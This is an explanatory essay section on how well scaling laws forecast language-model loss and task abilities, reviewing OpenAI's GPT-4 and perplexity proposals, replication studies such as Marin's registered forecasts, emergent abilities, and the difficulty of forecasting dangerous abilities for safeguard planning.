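| EU Code, 2025 | A written estimate, and a duty to act on foreseeable unacceptable risk | The company chooses its method |

Scaling laws matter most in the template, which no company is obliged to follow. Companies that have committed to acting on forecasts have mostly relied on judgement. The GPT-4 predictions may have made forecasting seem more respectable, but none of these companies has publicly tied a safeguard to the kind of calculation OpenAI made in 2022.

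### A threshold measured in loss

A proposal OpenAI made in November 2026 could change this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and OpenAI reports its logarithm. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that OpenAI measured the published values on its internal source code, the same kind of text it had used to predict GPT-4's loss.

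GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 on this scale and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70.

If developers agreed on a safety threshold in units of loss, the GPT-4 method would apply to it directly. A developer could use small models to predict how much compute a larger model would need to reach the threshold, and schedule its safeguards to match. The developer would no longer have to forecast the model's abilities, but whoever set the threshold would have to know which abilities appear at which loss.

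So far nobody has shown that they can predict which abilities will appear at which perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) collects reactions to the proposal. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to set limits around. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale. OpenAI's expectation about the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is such a prediction, but "transformative" is too vague to show which safeguards would be needed.

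thezvi welcomed the figures but pointed out that they cover only pre-training, and that differences in data and in the way models split text into tokens make it hard to compare companies. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. A threshold measured only in loss would have treated them as nearly the same, although OpenAI had improved its models a great deal in between through post-training.

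Eight days after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman added a rule in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026, under the same title). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) reports that OpenAI would use perplexity together with other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

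Downes dismissed the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This criticism is harsh on the principle, which would put the burden of proof on the developer, much as METR's template does. But it fairly describes the proposal's effect so far, because a developer can't schedule safeguards for a threshold that hasn't been given a value.

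## Attempts to repeat the prediction on other models

OpenAI's forecasts can support a general rule about safeguards only if developers can make similarly good forecasts for other models. Several groups have tried since 2023. Their error figures are hard to compare, because some groups extrapolated across a thousandfold gap in compute and others across a gap of less than threefold. Some also had the large model's results when they fitted their curves. A researcher who knows those results can adjust a method until it gives the right answer, without meaning to cheat.

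### The first open attempt

Hu and colleagues, who derived the pass-rate formula from the scaling law for loss, also ran the first open test of it. They trained two series of models with between 0.03 and 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They fitted curves to the results of the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, then predicted how often the 2.4-billion-parameter model would succeed at HumanEval, Date Understanding (working out dates) and Emoji Movie (naming a film from a string of emojis).

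Because small models rarely succeed at these tasks, Hu and colleagues sampled answers to each problem until one or two passed, then divided the number of passes by the number of attempts. On some tasks they allowed up to 100,000 attempts per problem. This method measures very low pass rates without wasting attempts on easy problems.

Estimating a model's pass rate by sampling only until its first pass overstates the rate on average, and the overstatement is proportionally larger for weaker models. A model with a true pass rate of 1% will sometimes pass on its first or second attempt, giving an estimate of 100% or 50%, and its average estimate is about 4.7%. If the large model's pass rate is estimated the same way, a close match between forecast and result doesn't rule out this error.

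The researchers made each forecast in two ways. The simpler method averaged the pass rates over the whole test and fit one curve. The other fit a curve to each problem and averaged the predictions. For problems the small models almost never solved, the researchers predicted the large model's loss on the correct answer and converted it to a pass rate, using the relationship between the two on easier problems.

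| Task and training data | Actual pass rate | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The abstract highlights the error of 0.05%, where the predicted pass rate was 0.05987 and the actual rate was 0.05990, a difference of three passes in 100,000 attempts. Much of this precision must be luck, because a pass rate based on one or two passes per problem is uncertain by far more than 0.05%. On the same benchmark, the same method was 3% off for the models trained on the mixture. Fitting each problem separately clearly helped in three of the four cases, but it more than doubled the error on Emoji Movie.

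The forecast also covered a very small gap in compute. Hu and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size, so going from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters multiplied compute by about 2.6. OpenAI's coding forecast covered at least a thousandfold increase. If a forecaster underestimates the exponent in OpenAI's formula by 0.05, the predicted negative logarithm of the pass rate will be about 5% too high after a 2.6-fold extrapolation and about 41% too high after a thousandfold one.

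Hu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested models of 10 billion parameters or more, and that some tasks did not follow the formula. Their way of measuring pass rates also doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. Their experiment supports the idea that a weak model's rare successes contain useful information, but is only a weak test of long-range forecasting.

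### Using loss to forecast benchmark scores

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, so other researchers have forecast scores in two steps, first predicting the large model's loss and then converting that loss to a score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on individual benchmarks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, which also describes two earlier versions.

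In one attempt, Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted two models' error rates, averaged over many tasks, from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. They could predict the same models' loss from experiments that used only a three-hundredth. OpenAI had also extrapolated ten times further for loss than for coding performance. An average over many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task, as the public forecasts of GPT-4 had shown.

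The other attempt was Meta's forecast for its largest Llama 3 model, published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta's small runs used at most 10²² operations each, and the finished model used 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 3,800 times as many. The published forecast covered one benchmark of school science questions, ARC-Challenge, and was only slightly too low.

This is the closest published parallel to OpenAI's coding forecast, but it was an easier test than the gap suggests. To convert loss to a score, Meta also used results from its older Llama 2 models, which were much larger than the models in the small runs. Llama 3 also scored above 95%, where a moderate error in the predicted loss hardly changes the predicted score.

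The Chinese company DeepSeek forecast only loss. In *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), it reported that it had used small training runs to accurately predict the loss of models trained with up to a thousand times as much compute. Like OpenAI, DeepSeek showed the match between forecast and result in a plot. Both companies published their forecasts together with the results, so outsiders can't confirm that the forecasts came first.

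Bhagia and colleagues published much more detail. They predicted the performance of two versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI: one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. To make the predictions, they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size.

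Together, the models in the ladder used 1.3% as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's "thousandth" refers to each small run separately. Measured that way, the ladder's largest model used about a 200th as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter model and an 80th as much as the smaller target.

The researchers first predicted the loss on the correct answer to each question, using a formula with separate terms for model size and amount of data. They then converted this loss to a score with an S-shaped curve, which is flat for models that only guess and flattens again near the highest scores. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model were as follows.

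| Benchmark | Predicted score | Actual score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 | −0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1 | 83.0 | −0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 61.6 | −1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 | +2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 | +3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 | −3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2 | 87.2 | −10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 | −11.1 |

The first four forecasts were good, and the errors for the smaller target model were similar. On the other four benchmarks, the average error across both models was 6.9 points. Most of these errors were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates when planning safeguards. On ARC-Easy, the forecast implied that the larger model would get 22.8% of the questions wrong, but it got 12.8% wrong.

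An error of 11 points is also large compared with the improvement a developer might want to predict. The larger model scored only 1.9 points higher than the smaller one on ARC-Challenge, so a developer could not have used the forecast to determine which of the two would cross a threshold set between their scores. On MMLU, the models were 2.6 points apart and the forecast errors were 0.6 and 0.3 points, so the forecast could have helped.

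Bhagia and colleagues found that the badly predicted benchmarks tended to be noisy, with scores that fluctuated from one saved version of a model to the next. Measuring this noise could help a forecaster decide which predictions to trust. But Bhagia and colleagues measured it near the end of the large models' training, and a forecaster would have to estimate it from small models.

Their study also tested its predictions against results that were already known. They designed the ladder of small models around an existing 7-billion-parameter target and took the learning rates and batch sizes from its settings. They compared several versions of the method and preferred the one that worked best on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most. They also left out two benchmarks on which the small models did not improve steadily. These were reasonable choices for developing a method, but they probably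 make its errors look smaller than they would be on a new model.

Bhagia and colleagues calculated a model's loss on each answer option and counted the option with the lowest loss as its answer. The scores developers usually advertise come from a different format, in which the model sees all the options and picks a letter, but the ladder models were too small to do this reliably. Predicting the usual MMLU score would require another step, just as OpenAI would have needed one to turn its coding forecasts into a HumanEval score.

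### Predicting scores directly from compute

Errors in a two-step forecast can add up or cancel out. When Bhagia and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter model's true loss in the second step, they predicted a score of about 57 on ARC-Challenge, against an actual score of 61.9. Using the predicted loss lowered the forecast to 51.5, so each step caused roughly half of the error.

Social IQa was one of the four good results, but this was partly luck, because the errors in the two steps offset each other. The first step predicted too high a loss, which lowered the forecast, and the second step gave too high a score for any given loss. For the smaller model, the second step alone would have given a score almost 3 points too high, but the combined forecast was 1.2 points too low.

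In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues predict accuracy directly from training compute, instead of first predicting the loss and then using it to predict accuracy. They found that the logarithm of a model's accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute on several popular benchmarks. Their law resembles OpenAI's coding formula, but it uses accuracy on a whole benchmark instead of pass rates on individual problems. They report that it extrapolates better than the two-step method, which they consider prone to compounding errors.

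Bhagia and colleagues had also tried predicting scores in a single step. It helped on some tasks, but their two-step method did better on MMLU and HellaSwag. The disagreement may come from the formulas each group used or from how they trained their models. The simple law of Krajewski and colleagues assumes that every model is trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. The ladder models were trained on between 20 and 200 tokens per parameter, and the two OLMo 2 models on roughly 380 and 570. A formula with compute as its only input gives the same prediction for a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on less, if both used the same compute.

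A developer can meet this condition by planning the small runs to match the large one, as OpenAI did when it trained its small models with the same method as GPT-4. This is harder when the developer decides partway through to train for longer, or wants to reuse small models from another project.

The reliability of direct forecasts is even less settled when the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one. Schaeffer and colleagues' single-attempt forecasts for the Pythia models were reliable only across about a hundredfold gap in compute. They studied models that already existed, so they did not test prediction in advance.

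### Marin's public forecasts

The Marin project has published forecasts before its large training runs finished, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-4. David Hall and Percy Liang started the project at Stanford University in 2024, and a nonprofit called Open Athena now employs its full-time engineers. Marin releases its code, data recipes and training records, including those of runs still in progress.

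Marin's first scaling suite, Delphi, contains models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. According to the model card for one of them, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance, using 300 times less compute than that model's training run. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result. The largest model had 25 billion parameters and used about 1/220 of the outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

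Small percentage errors in loss can correspond to much larger errors in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. With the illustrative constants used earlier for GPT-4's loss, a forecaster who expected no improvement from a 300-fold increase in compute would be only about 10% off. An error of 1% is equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of two, and an error of 0.2% to misjudging it by about 15%. By this measure, the Delphi forecast was still very good.

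Marin then forecast the loss of larger models with a different design, mixture-of-experts, which saves compute by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported a predicted loss of 2.252 for one with 129 billion parameters. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reported that the result was within 1% of the prediction. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reported that a second model, Snowball, with 67 billion parameters and ten times as much training data, also came within 1% of its target.

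Marin's record is better evidence than a single success because it covers two types of model and very different amounts of data. But the team worked hard to make its models predictable. Dial wrote that a registered forecast is meaningful only if the team puts effort into it and chooses a design it is confident will scale predictably. The evidence that earlier designs were stable would not have applied to a very different one, so such a design needed a larger advantage to justify the risk.

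The Marin team trained an earlier 32-billion-parameter model without this preparation. It chose the model's settings with little testing and used whatever hardware was available. According to Hall, the loss spiked repeatedly, and the team had to change the model's design during the run to finish it. A company racing its competitors may prefer a promising new design to a predictable one, and its forecasts would then deserve less trust than Marin's.

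In August 2026 the Marin team began its largest run, a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, put the planned compute at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of the outside estimate for GPT-4. Before the run, the team trained models of four sizes, from 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the planned compute.

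These small runs also had abnormal gradients, the values used to adjust the model's parameters during training, so the team added a penalty to keep the model's outputs from growing too large. Dial found that without the penalty the loss could rise uncontrollably in long runs. Testing before launch also revealed a calculation error that occurred about once in 10,000 steps, in about one run in ten. An error that rare could easily be absent from a few small runs, and the curve fitted to their results would not reveal it.

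Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the team publicly predicted the model's score on a benchmark called Paloma, using runs 300 times smaller. This is another forecast of loss rather than task performance, because Paloma measures how well a model predicts text from many different sources.

The team planned to keep improving the model during training, so Open Athena described the prediction as a lower bound on performance. This makes it a weaker test of the method, because the improvements could explain a much better result than predicted, and only a worse result would clearly count against the forecast. For safeguards, a developer would also want an upper bound, because the danger is that the model turns out more capable than expected.

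About two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was "lining up with our predictions". Pre-training finished on 5 November, almost four weeks ahead of schedule. By then the team had changed the mixture of training data and twice increased the length of text the model could handle at once. Comparing the result with the original forecast therefore tests the effect of these changes as well as the scaling law.

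Marin also forecast Delphi's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. The small runs were of little direct use for this, because models trained with fewer than about 10²¹ operations scored near chance. But the probabilities these models gave to correct answers improved smoothly, so Marin used the small runs to predict those probabilities, then converted the probabilities to scores with a curve fitted to models from outside the suite.

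This method works well for a developer that is catching up, because other organisations have already trained models at the level it is trying to predict. Meta had a similar advantage with its Llama 2 models. But a developer at the frontier may be trying to predict an ability that no existing model has, and it would then have to extend the conversion curve beyond every model used to fit it.

### GPT-4.5

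Mark Chen said GPT-4.5 matched OpenAI's projections, but OpenAI did not publish those projections. The model should have been the best test of whether OpenAI could repeat its success in predicting GPT-4's performance.

OpenAI released some of the missing information in November 2026, when Pachocki's post included a chart of the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, including GPT-4.5. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the chart as evidence that pre-training was still producing better models, and found it fascinating how well loss still tracked people's impressions of how useful the models were.

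However, the chart plots the models by when OpenAI released or tested them, not by how much compute they used, and Raschka wished for a version with compute on the horizontal axis. Better data or model designs can also lower loss over time, so a steady decline doesn't show that any particular scaling law held. Even a chart with compute would not show what OpenAI had expected of GPT-4.5 before training it. The chart is some evidence against the claim that larger models had stopped improving, but it can't confirm Chen's account.

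### Comparing the forecasts

The table's second column shows how many times more compute the target used than the largest small run, where the figures allow a comparison.

| Forecast | Gap in compute | Result | Made in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4's loss | At least 10,000 | Close, with no error figure | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI, GPT-4's coding | At least 1,000 | Close for most problems, too high for the easiest | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
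| Hu and colleagues, HumanEval | 2.6 | 0.05% and 3% off | Yes, by their account |
| DeepSeek, loss | Up to 1,000 | Close | Published with the result |
| Meta, Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge | 3,800 for the first step | Slightly too low | Published with the result |
| Bhagia and colleagues, eight benchmarks | 80 to 200 | About 2 points off or less on four, 6.9 on average on the others | No, fitted afterwards |
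| Schaeffer and colleagues, GSM8K | About 100 | Less reliable with a larger gap | No, fitted afterwards |
| Marin, Delphi's loss | 300 | Within 0.2% | Yes, registered |
| Marin, 129-billion-parameter model's loss | – | Within 1% | Yes, registered |
| Marin, 535-billion-parameter model's loss | 300 | On track two weeks into the run | Yes, published |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | Undisclosed | As projected, according to Chen | Yes, by OpenAI's account |

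The evidence supports the second premise well for loss. Companies and a small nonprofit team have made accurate forecasts, and Marin made its forecasts openly enough for outsiders to check. Marin extrapolated across a 300-fold gap, much smaller than OpenAI's 10,000-fold gap, so no public result yet confirms that anyone else can extrapolate as far as OpenAI did. The successful forecasts also come from developers that kept their training methods consistent and tuned them carefully.

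The evidence is weaker for performance on tasks. Meta's forecast covered a gap as large as OpenAI's, but it was for one benchmark and drew on larger models. The most detailed study, by Bhagia and colleagues, predicted half of its benchmarks well but missed two of the others by 8 points or more, even though the models were already finished. A developer using the same method on a new dangerous ability would not know beforehand whether it was predictable, like MMLU, or harder to predict, like ARC-Challenge.

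## Why loss is easier to forecast than abilities

The third premise is that the method works for the abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network. An accurate forecast of a model's loss does little to help predict these abilities.

Loss is easier to forecast partly because it is an average over every token in a large body of text, and one ability may affect very few of those tokens. Suppose a new ability cuts the loss on one token in every 100,000 from 5 to 0.1. The average loss falls by about 0.00005. An excellent forecast, within 0.2% of a loss of 2, could still be off by 0.004, which is about 80 times as much. The forecast would look equally good whether or not the model had gained the ability.

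### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. As compute increases, scores stay close to random guessing over a wide range and then rise steeply.

One example from Wei and colleagues was a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until their training used about 2 × 10²² operations, at which point their scores jumped. LaMDA, a family of Google models, needed about 10²³ operations. The researchers noted that better training data might produce the jump with fewer operations.

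A second example shows how a flat trend can mislead experts. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one solved example, and its developers suggested that its design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, the flat scores would have been falsely reassuring about the next larger model.

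For six of the tasks with sudden jumps, Wei and colleagues also measured the models' loss on the correct answers. The loss fell even among small models whose scores were flat, so those models were getting better in a way that the scores didn't measure. But Wei and colleagues could not use the loss to predict when the scores would jump.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task has L independent steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^L. For a task with ten steps, this gives:

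| Success rate on each step | Average number of steps right | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

If a task requires ten correct steps, raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 95% lifts the success rate on the whole task from about 11% to 60%. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model that gets 60% of the steps right has a 55% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such tasks.

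Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. They rescored the same answers by how much of each was wrong, instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, and found smooth improvement. Even under the all-or-nothing rule, testing on many more problems showed that the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests and the source of many claimed emergent abilities. Over 92% of the claims depended on one of two scoring rules: an exact match with the right answer, or picking the right option from a list.

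The logarithm of the success rate changes smoothly even when the rate itself seems to jump, which is encouraging for forecasters. OpenAI used this smooth change in its coding forecast.

Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters; for example, someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use. He agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists objected that the 2023 paper does not explain how to predict which scores will jump.

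OpenAI's coding forecast and some later forecasts partly answer Wei's objection. Still, converting a smooth measure into a success rate magnifies errors. If a forecaster predicts 93% success on each of a task's ten steps and the true figure is 95%, the forecast for the whole task will be 48% instead of 60%.

How much the all-or-nothing score matters also depends on how people use the model. An attacker who can check each step and have the model retry each failed step once would raise the success rate per step from 80% to 96%, and the success rate on the whole task from 11% to 66%. In that case the smooth measure is a better guide to the danger, and a developer that tracked only completed tasks would notice the danger late.

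The way a task is scored doesn't explain every jump in ability. Wei pointed to a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss curve itself bends sharply. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that, at a given difficulty, a Transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, so changing the scoring rule would not let a model with fewer layers solve it.

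Chance can matter too. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers repeat a training run with different random starting points, the results sometimes fall into two separate groups. In those cases, even a perfect forecast could give only the odds that a single expensive run would end up in the better group.

### Why multiple-choice scores are erratic

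Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why their scores are especially hard to forecast. The tester counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

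Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong option 3%, with the rest spread over other possible text. A larger model gives the right option 6%. It gets the question right if the wrong option has risen to 5%, but not if the wrong option has risen to 7%. A forecaster who had correctly predicted only the 6% would not know whether the larger model would get the question right.

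Schaeffer and colleagues used five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the models' results followed training compute, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. One of the benchmarks was ARC-Challenge, where Bhagia and colleagues' forecast had missed by 11 points. About 90% of the questions scored above 0.75 when results were measured by the logarithm of the right option's probability, but only about 40% did when they were measured by that option's share of the probability given to all the options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the connection further.

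Using a smoother scoring rule, the Brier score, did not solve the problem. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and it had made some of the sudden jumps disappear in the 2023 study. Here it followed compute no better than the right option's share of the probability did, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested forecasting those probabilities as well.

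OpenAI's coding problems had no options to choose from, so the success of that forecast is weak evidence about multiple-choice tests.

### Tasks that speed up

Hu and colleagues found a different problem when they measured very low success rates directly. They tested their models on 20 questions from each of eight BIG-Bench tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of the tasks, performance improved faster and faster as the models grew, so a straight line fitted to the smaller models' results on the usual logarithmic axes would have underestimated the larger models' performance. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, which left too few results to judge the shape of the curve.

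Hu and colleagues proved that the curve slows down when a task's steps improve at different speeds, so having several steps can't explain this acceleration. They suggested instead that a model may contain several internal methods, or circuits, for solving the same problem. A crude method might work best in small models but improve slowly, while a better one might be almost useless at first but improve quickly.

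The invented figures in the table show how this could mislead a forecaster. Each method follows OpenAI's coding formula, and the model's success rate is that of whichever method works better.

| Compute (large model = 1) | Crude method | Better method | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 4.2% | 0.0007% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 5.9% | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| 1/100 | 8.1% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 1 | 13.5% | 74.1% | 74.1% |

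A forecaster who fitted a curve to the two smallest models' results under the crude method would predict 13.5% for the large model, but the true figure is 74.1%. More attempts per problem would not help, because the curve already fits the small models perfectly. Underestimates like this are the dangerous kind of error when planning safeguards. Early results can mislead in real models too, as with Hindsight Neglect, where the early trend even pointed downwards.

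The evidence for competing methods is weak. A curve that assumes two methods fitted the results better than a curve that assumes one, but it also has more adjustable constants, which usually improves the fit. Hu and colleagues did not look for the two methods inside the models, and they called their test of the idea superficial. The acceleration is better established, though only for models with up to 2.4 billion parameters.

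### How many tasks are predictable

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested forecasts on models that already existed. The researchers collected BIG-Bench and MMLU results for 11 model designs at 36 sizes, fitted S-shaped curves to the weaker models' results, and compared the extended curves with the stronger models' results. Their forecasts of average scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points on average.

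Individual tasks were less predictable. Forecast errors were below 10% for over half of them, but much larger for some, particularly multiple-choice tasks. The method also needed results from models that had already made some progress, because a steep rise was hard to predict from the results of weak models. These forecasts covered a much smaller gap in compute than OpenAI's coding forecast.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues, which had successfully predicted average error rates. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the models' loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much or showed no trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls this variety a major obstacle to extrapolation because no single formula fits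 every task.

The two surveys judged predictability by different standards. Epoch AI measured the size of the forecast errors. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores formed a straight line after a simple transformation, so a task with a steep S-shaped curve failed their test even though Epoch AI's method might have predicted it. Both surveys used ordinary benchmarks, so neither shows how likely it is that a particular dangerous ability will be predictable.

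Lourie and colleagues also found that small changes to an experiment can change the result. They compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, and the trends looked different on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell as the models improved in one study, but followed a clean trend in the other, which used more answer options and differed in some other details. Even if someone else has found a task predictable, a developer therefore has to check that on its own models.

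The choice of text used to measure loss can also change how models compare. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, using a test of answering questions in conversation. The collection that seemed to give better scores at the same loss changed when they measured loss on computer code instead of web text. This is a problem for OpenAI's proposal to compare companies' models by their loss on OpenAI's own code, because models trained on different data could have the same loss but different abilities.

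Loss is a much better guide to abilities when the training data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 study of small-scale experiments relied on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities once they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. A developer that has seen an ability appear at a certain loss could then forecast when a model with a different design would gain it. This method does not cover abilities that no model has yet shown.

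### Attempts to restore predictability

Lourie, Hu and Cho cautioned that their finding applied to current practice and that better techniques might overcome the difficulties. The power law that Krajewski and colleagues found for accuracy gives this optimism some support. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that forecasts of task scores have generally been much noisier than forecasts of loss.

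Some of the forecast error comes from the benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues noticed on eight benchmarks that noisier ones tend to have larger forecast errors, and *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this on 30. Noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in error, so even a very steady benchmark can be hard to forecast.

Heineman and colleagues reduced the errors by averaging scores from several saved versions of a model, switching to smoother measures and dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. These remedies help a developer choose good tests of general ability, where it can drop an erratic set of school science questions. They are more limited for safety, because a developer still has to worry about cyberattacks even if some other skill is easier to forecast.

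In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) instead measured how well models predicted each token of an expert's written solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give high probabilities to the crucial steps when it sees the steps before them. They combined these measurements into proxy metrics, which indirectly measure whether a model can do the task.

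Researchers used early versions of a model to predict its accuracy after up to 18 times as much training compute, with about half the error of existing methods. They also predicted how 18 reasoning models would rank on six hard tests. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the real ranking, their method scored 0.81 on average, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. This is further evidence that loss is a poor way to compare models trained by different methods.

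The 18-fold forecast has a drawback for safeguards because it needs early versions of the model itself, so training must already have begun. The method also needs expert solutions, which are easy to obtain for mathematics problems. For a biological weapon, however, those solutions would be working instructions that would themselves need protection.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, describes overall loss as predictable before training but says that sudden changes still prevent this kind of extrapolation for individual abilities. Researchers have responded by trying to forecast specific behaviours directly, such as whether a model will memorise a particular passage.

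### Measuring a dangerous ability

To use OpenAI's method on a dangerous ability, a developer needs small models that sometimes succeed at it. Patel and colleagues point out that on hard reasoning tasks, small models may all have the same accuracy, which leaves no trend to fit. If a model gets each step of a ten-step cyberattack right 30% of the time, it will complete the attack about once in 170,000 attempts. Sampling that many short Python functions is feasible, but each attempt at an attack might involve hours of work on a simulated network.

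Measuring each step separately would take far fewer attempts. The same model would succeed at a single step about three times in ten, so a few hundred would give a good estimate. But the developer would have to know the steps in advance, and a more capable model might find a different way to carry out the attack.

The developer must also be able to score the results. A computer can check whether a program works or whether an attacker has gained access to a test machine. For chemical and biological weapons, though, METR suggests comparing people who have the model with people who don't. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that such studies can take months to plan, run and analyse, which is too slow to repeat for every new model.

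It proposes using past studies to estimate how benchmark scores relate to the extra harm a person could do with a model's help. In simplified form,

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where U is the extra ability to cause harm, each B is a benchmark score, and each β shows how much that benchmark matters. The weights could differ between types of harm, since the benchmarks that warn of biological risk may not warn of cyberattacks. A developer could forecast the benchmark scores and use the formula to turn them into a forecast of harm.

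This is a proposal, and estimating the weights would take a lot of data. A study of people using one model gives only one value of U for each type of harm, so a formula with five benchmarks would need results from more than five models before anyone could check how well it fits. A benchmark that tracked harm in earlier models might also stop doing so once every new model gets nearly full marks.

Even for finished models, it is hard to tell whether a benchmark reveals real danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the science of evaluating advanced AI systems "not fully mature". If testers can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, nobody can check a forecast that it would.

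### Forecasts of agent skills

Cybersecurity and AI research are the best areas to try forecasting a dangerous ability, because computers can score many of the tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts scores for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks. It covers Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges; RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research; and SWE-Bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software.

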